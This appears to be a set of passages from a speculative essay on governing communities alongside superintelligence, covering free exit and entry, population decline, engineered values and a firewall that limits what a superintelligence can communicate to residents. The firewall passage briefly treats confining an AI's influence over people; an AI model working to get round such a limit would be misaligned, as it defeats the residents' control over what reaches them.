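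Ramsahoye favors the freedom to leave and enter communities and to found new ones. He would allow targeted, nonviolent intervention against a regime that used its independence to trap people. He also wants strong defenses against cultures that try to take over others, and if those defenses fail, he thinks the others may have to exclude or even eliminate such cultures. Someone has to enforce these protections, so indifference alone can't guarantee that people will be able to leave a territory.

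Freedom to leave might also empty the territory. If 2% of residents left each year, nobody arrived, and births only replaced deaths, a town of 10,000 would shrink to about 1,300 in a century. This need not happen, since Amish communities grow even though their young people can leave. But Amish people who leave get an ordinary American life, while people who left the territory might be offered centuries of health. A community might try to keep its members by raising children who can't want to leave. Ramsahoye warns that advanced technology could make this reliable, by letting the community design minds that already share its values.

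A firewall is easier to reconcile with free exit than with free entry, because people can leave without bringing anything in. The only outside information they need is that the higher levels exist and that they may go there. The residents could write that message themselves and fix its wording, much as Lampson's customers decided in advance what a program could send. A few sentences from their own teachers would leave a superintelligence little opportunity to influence them, but a 20-year-old would have little basis for deciding whether to become something that can't easily come home. A fuller account would have to come from someone who had lived at the higher levels and was no longer an ordinary human.
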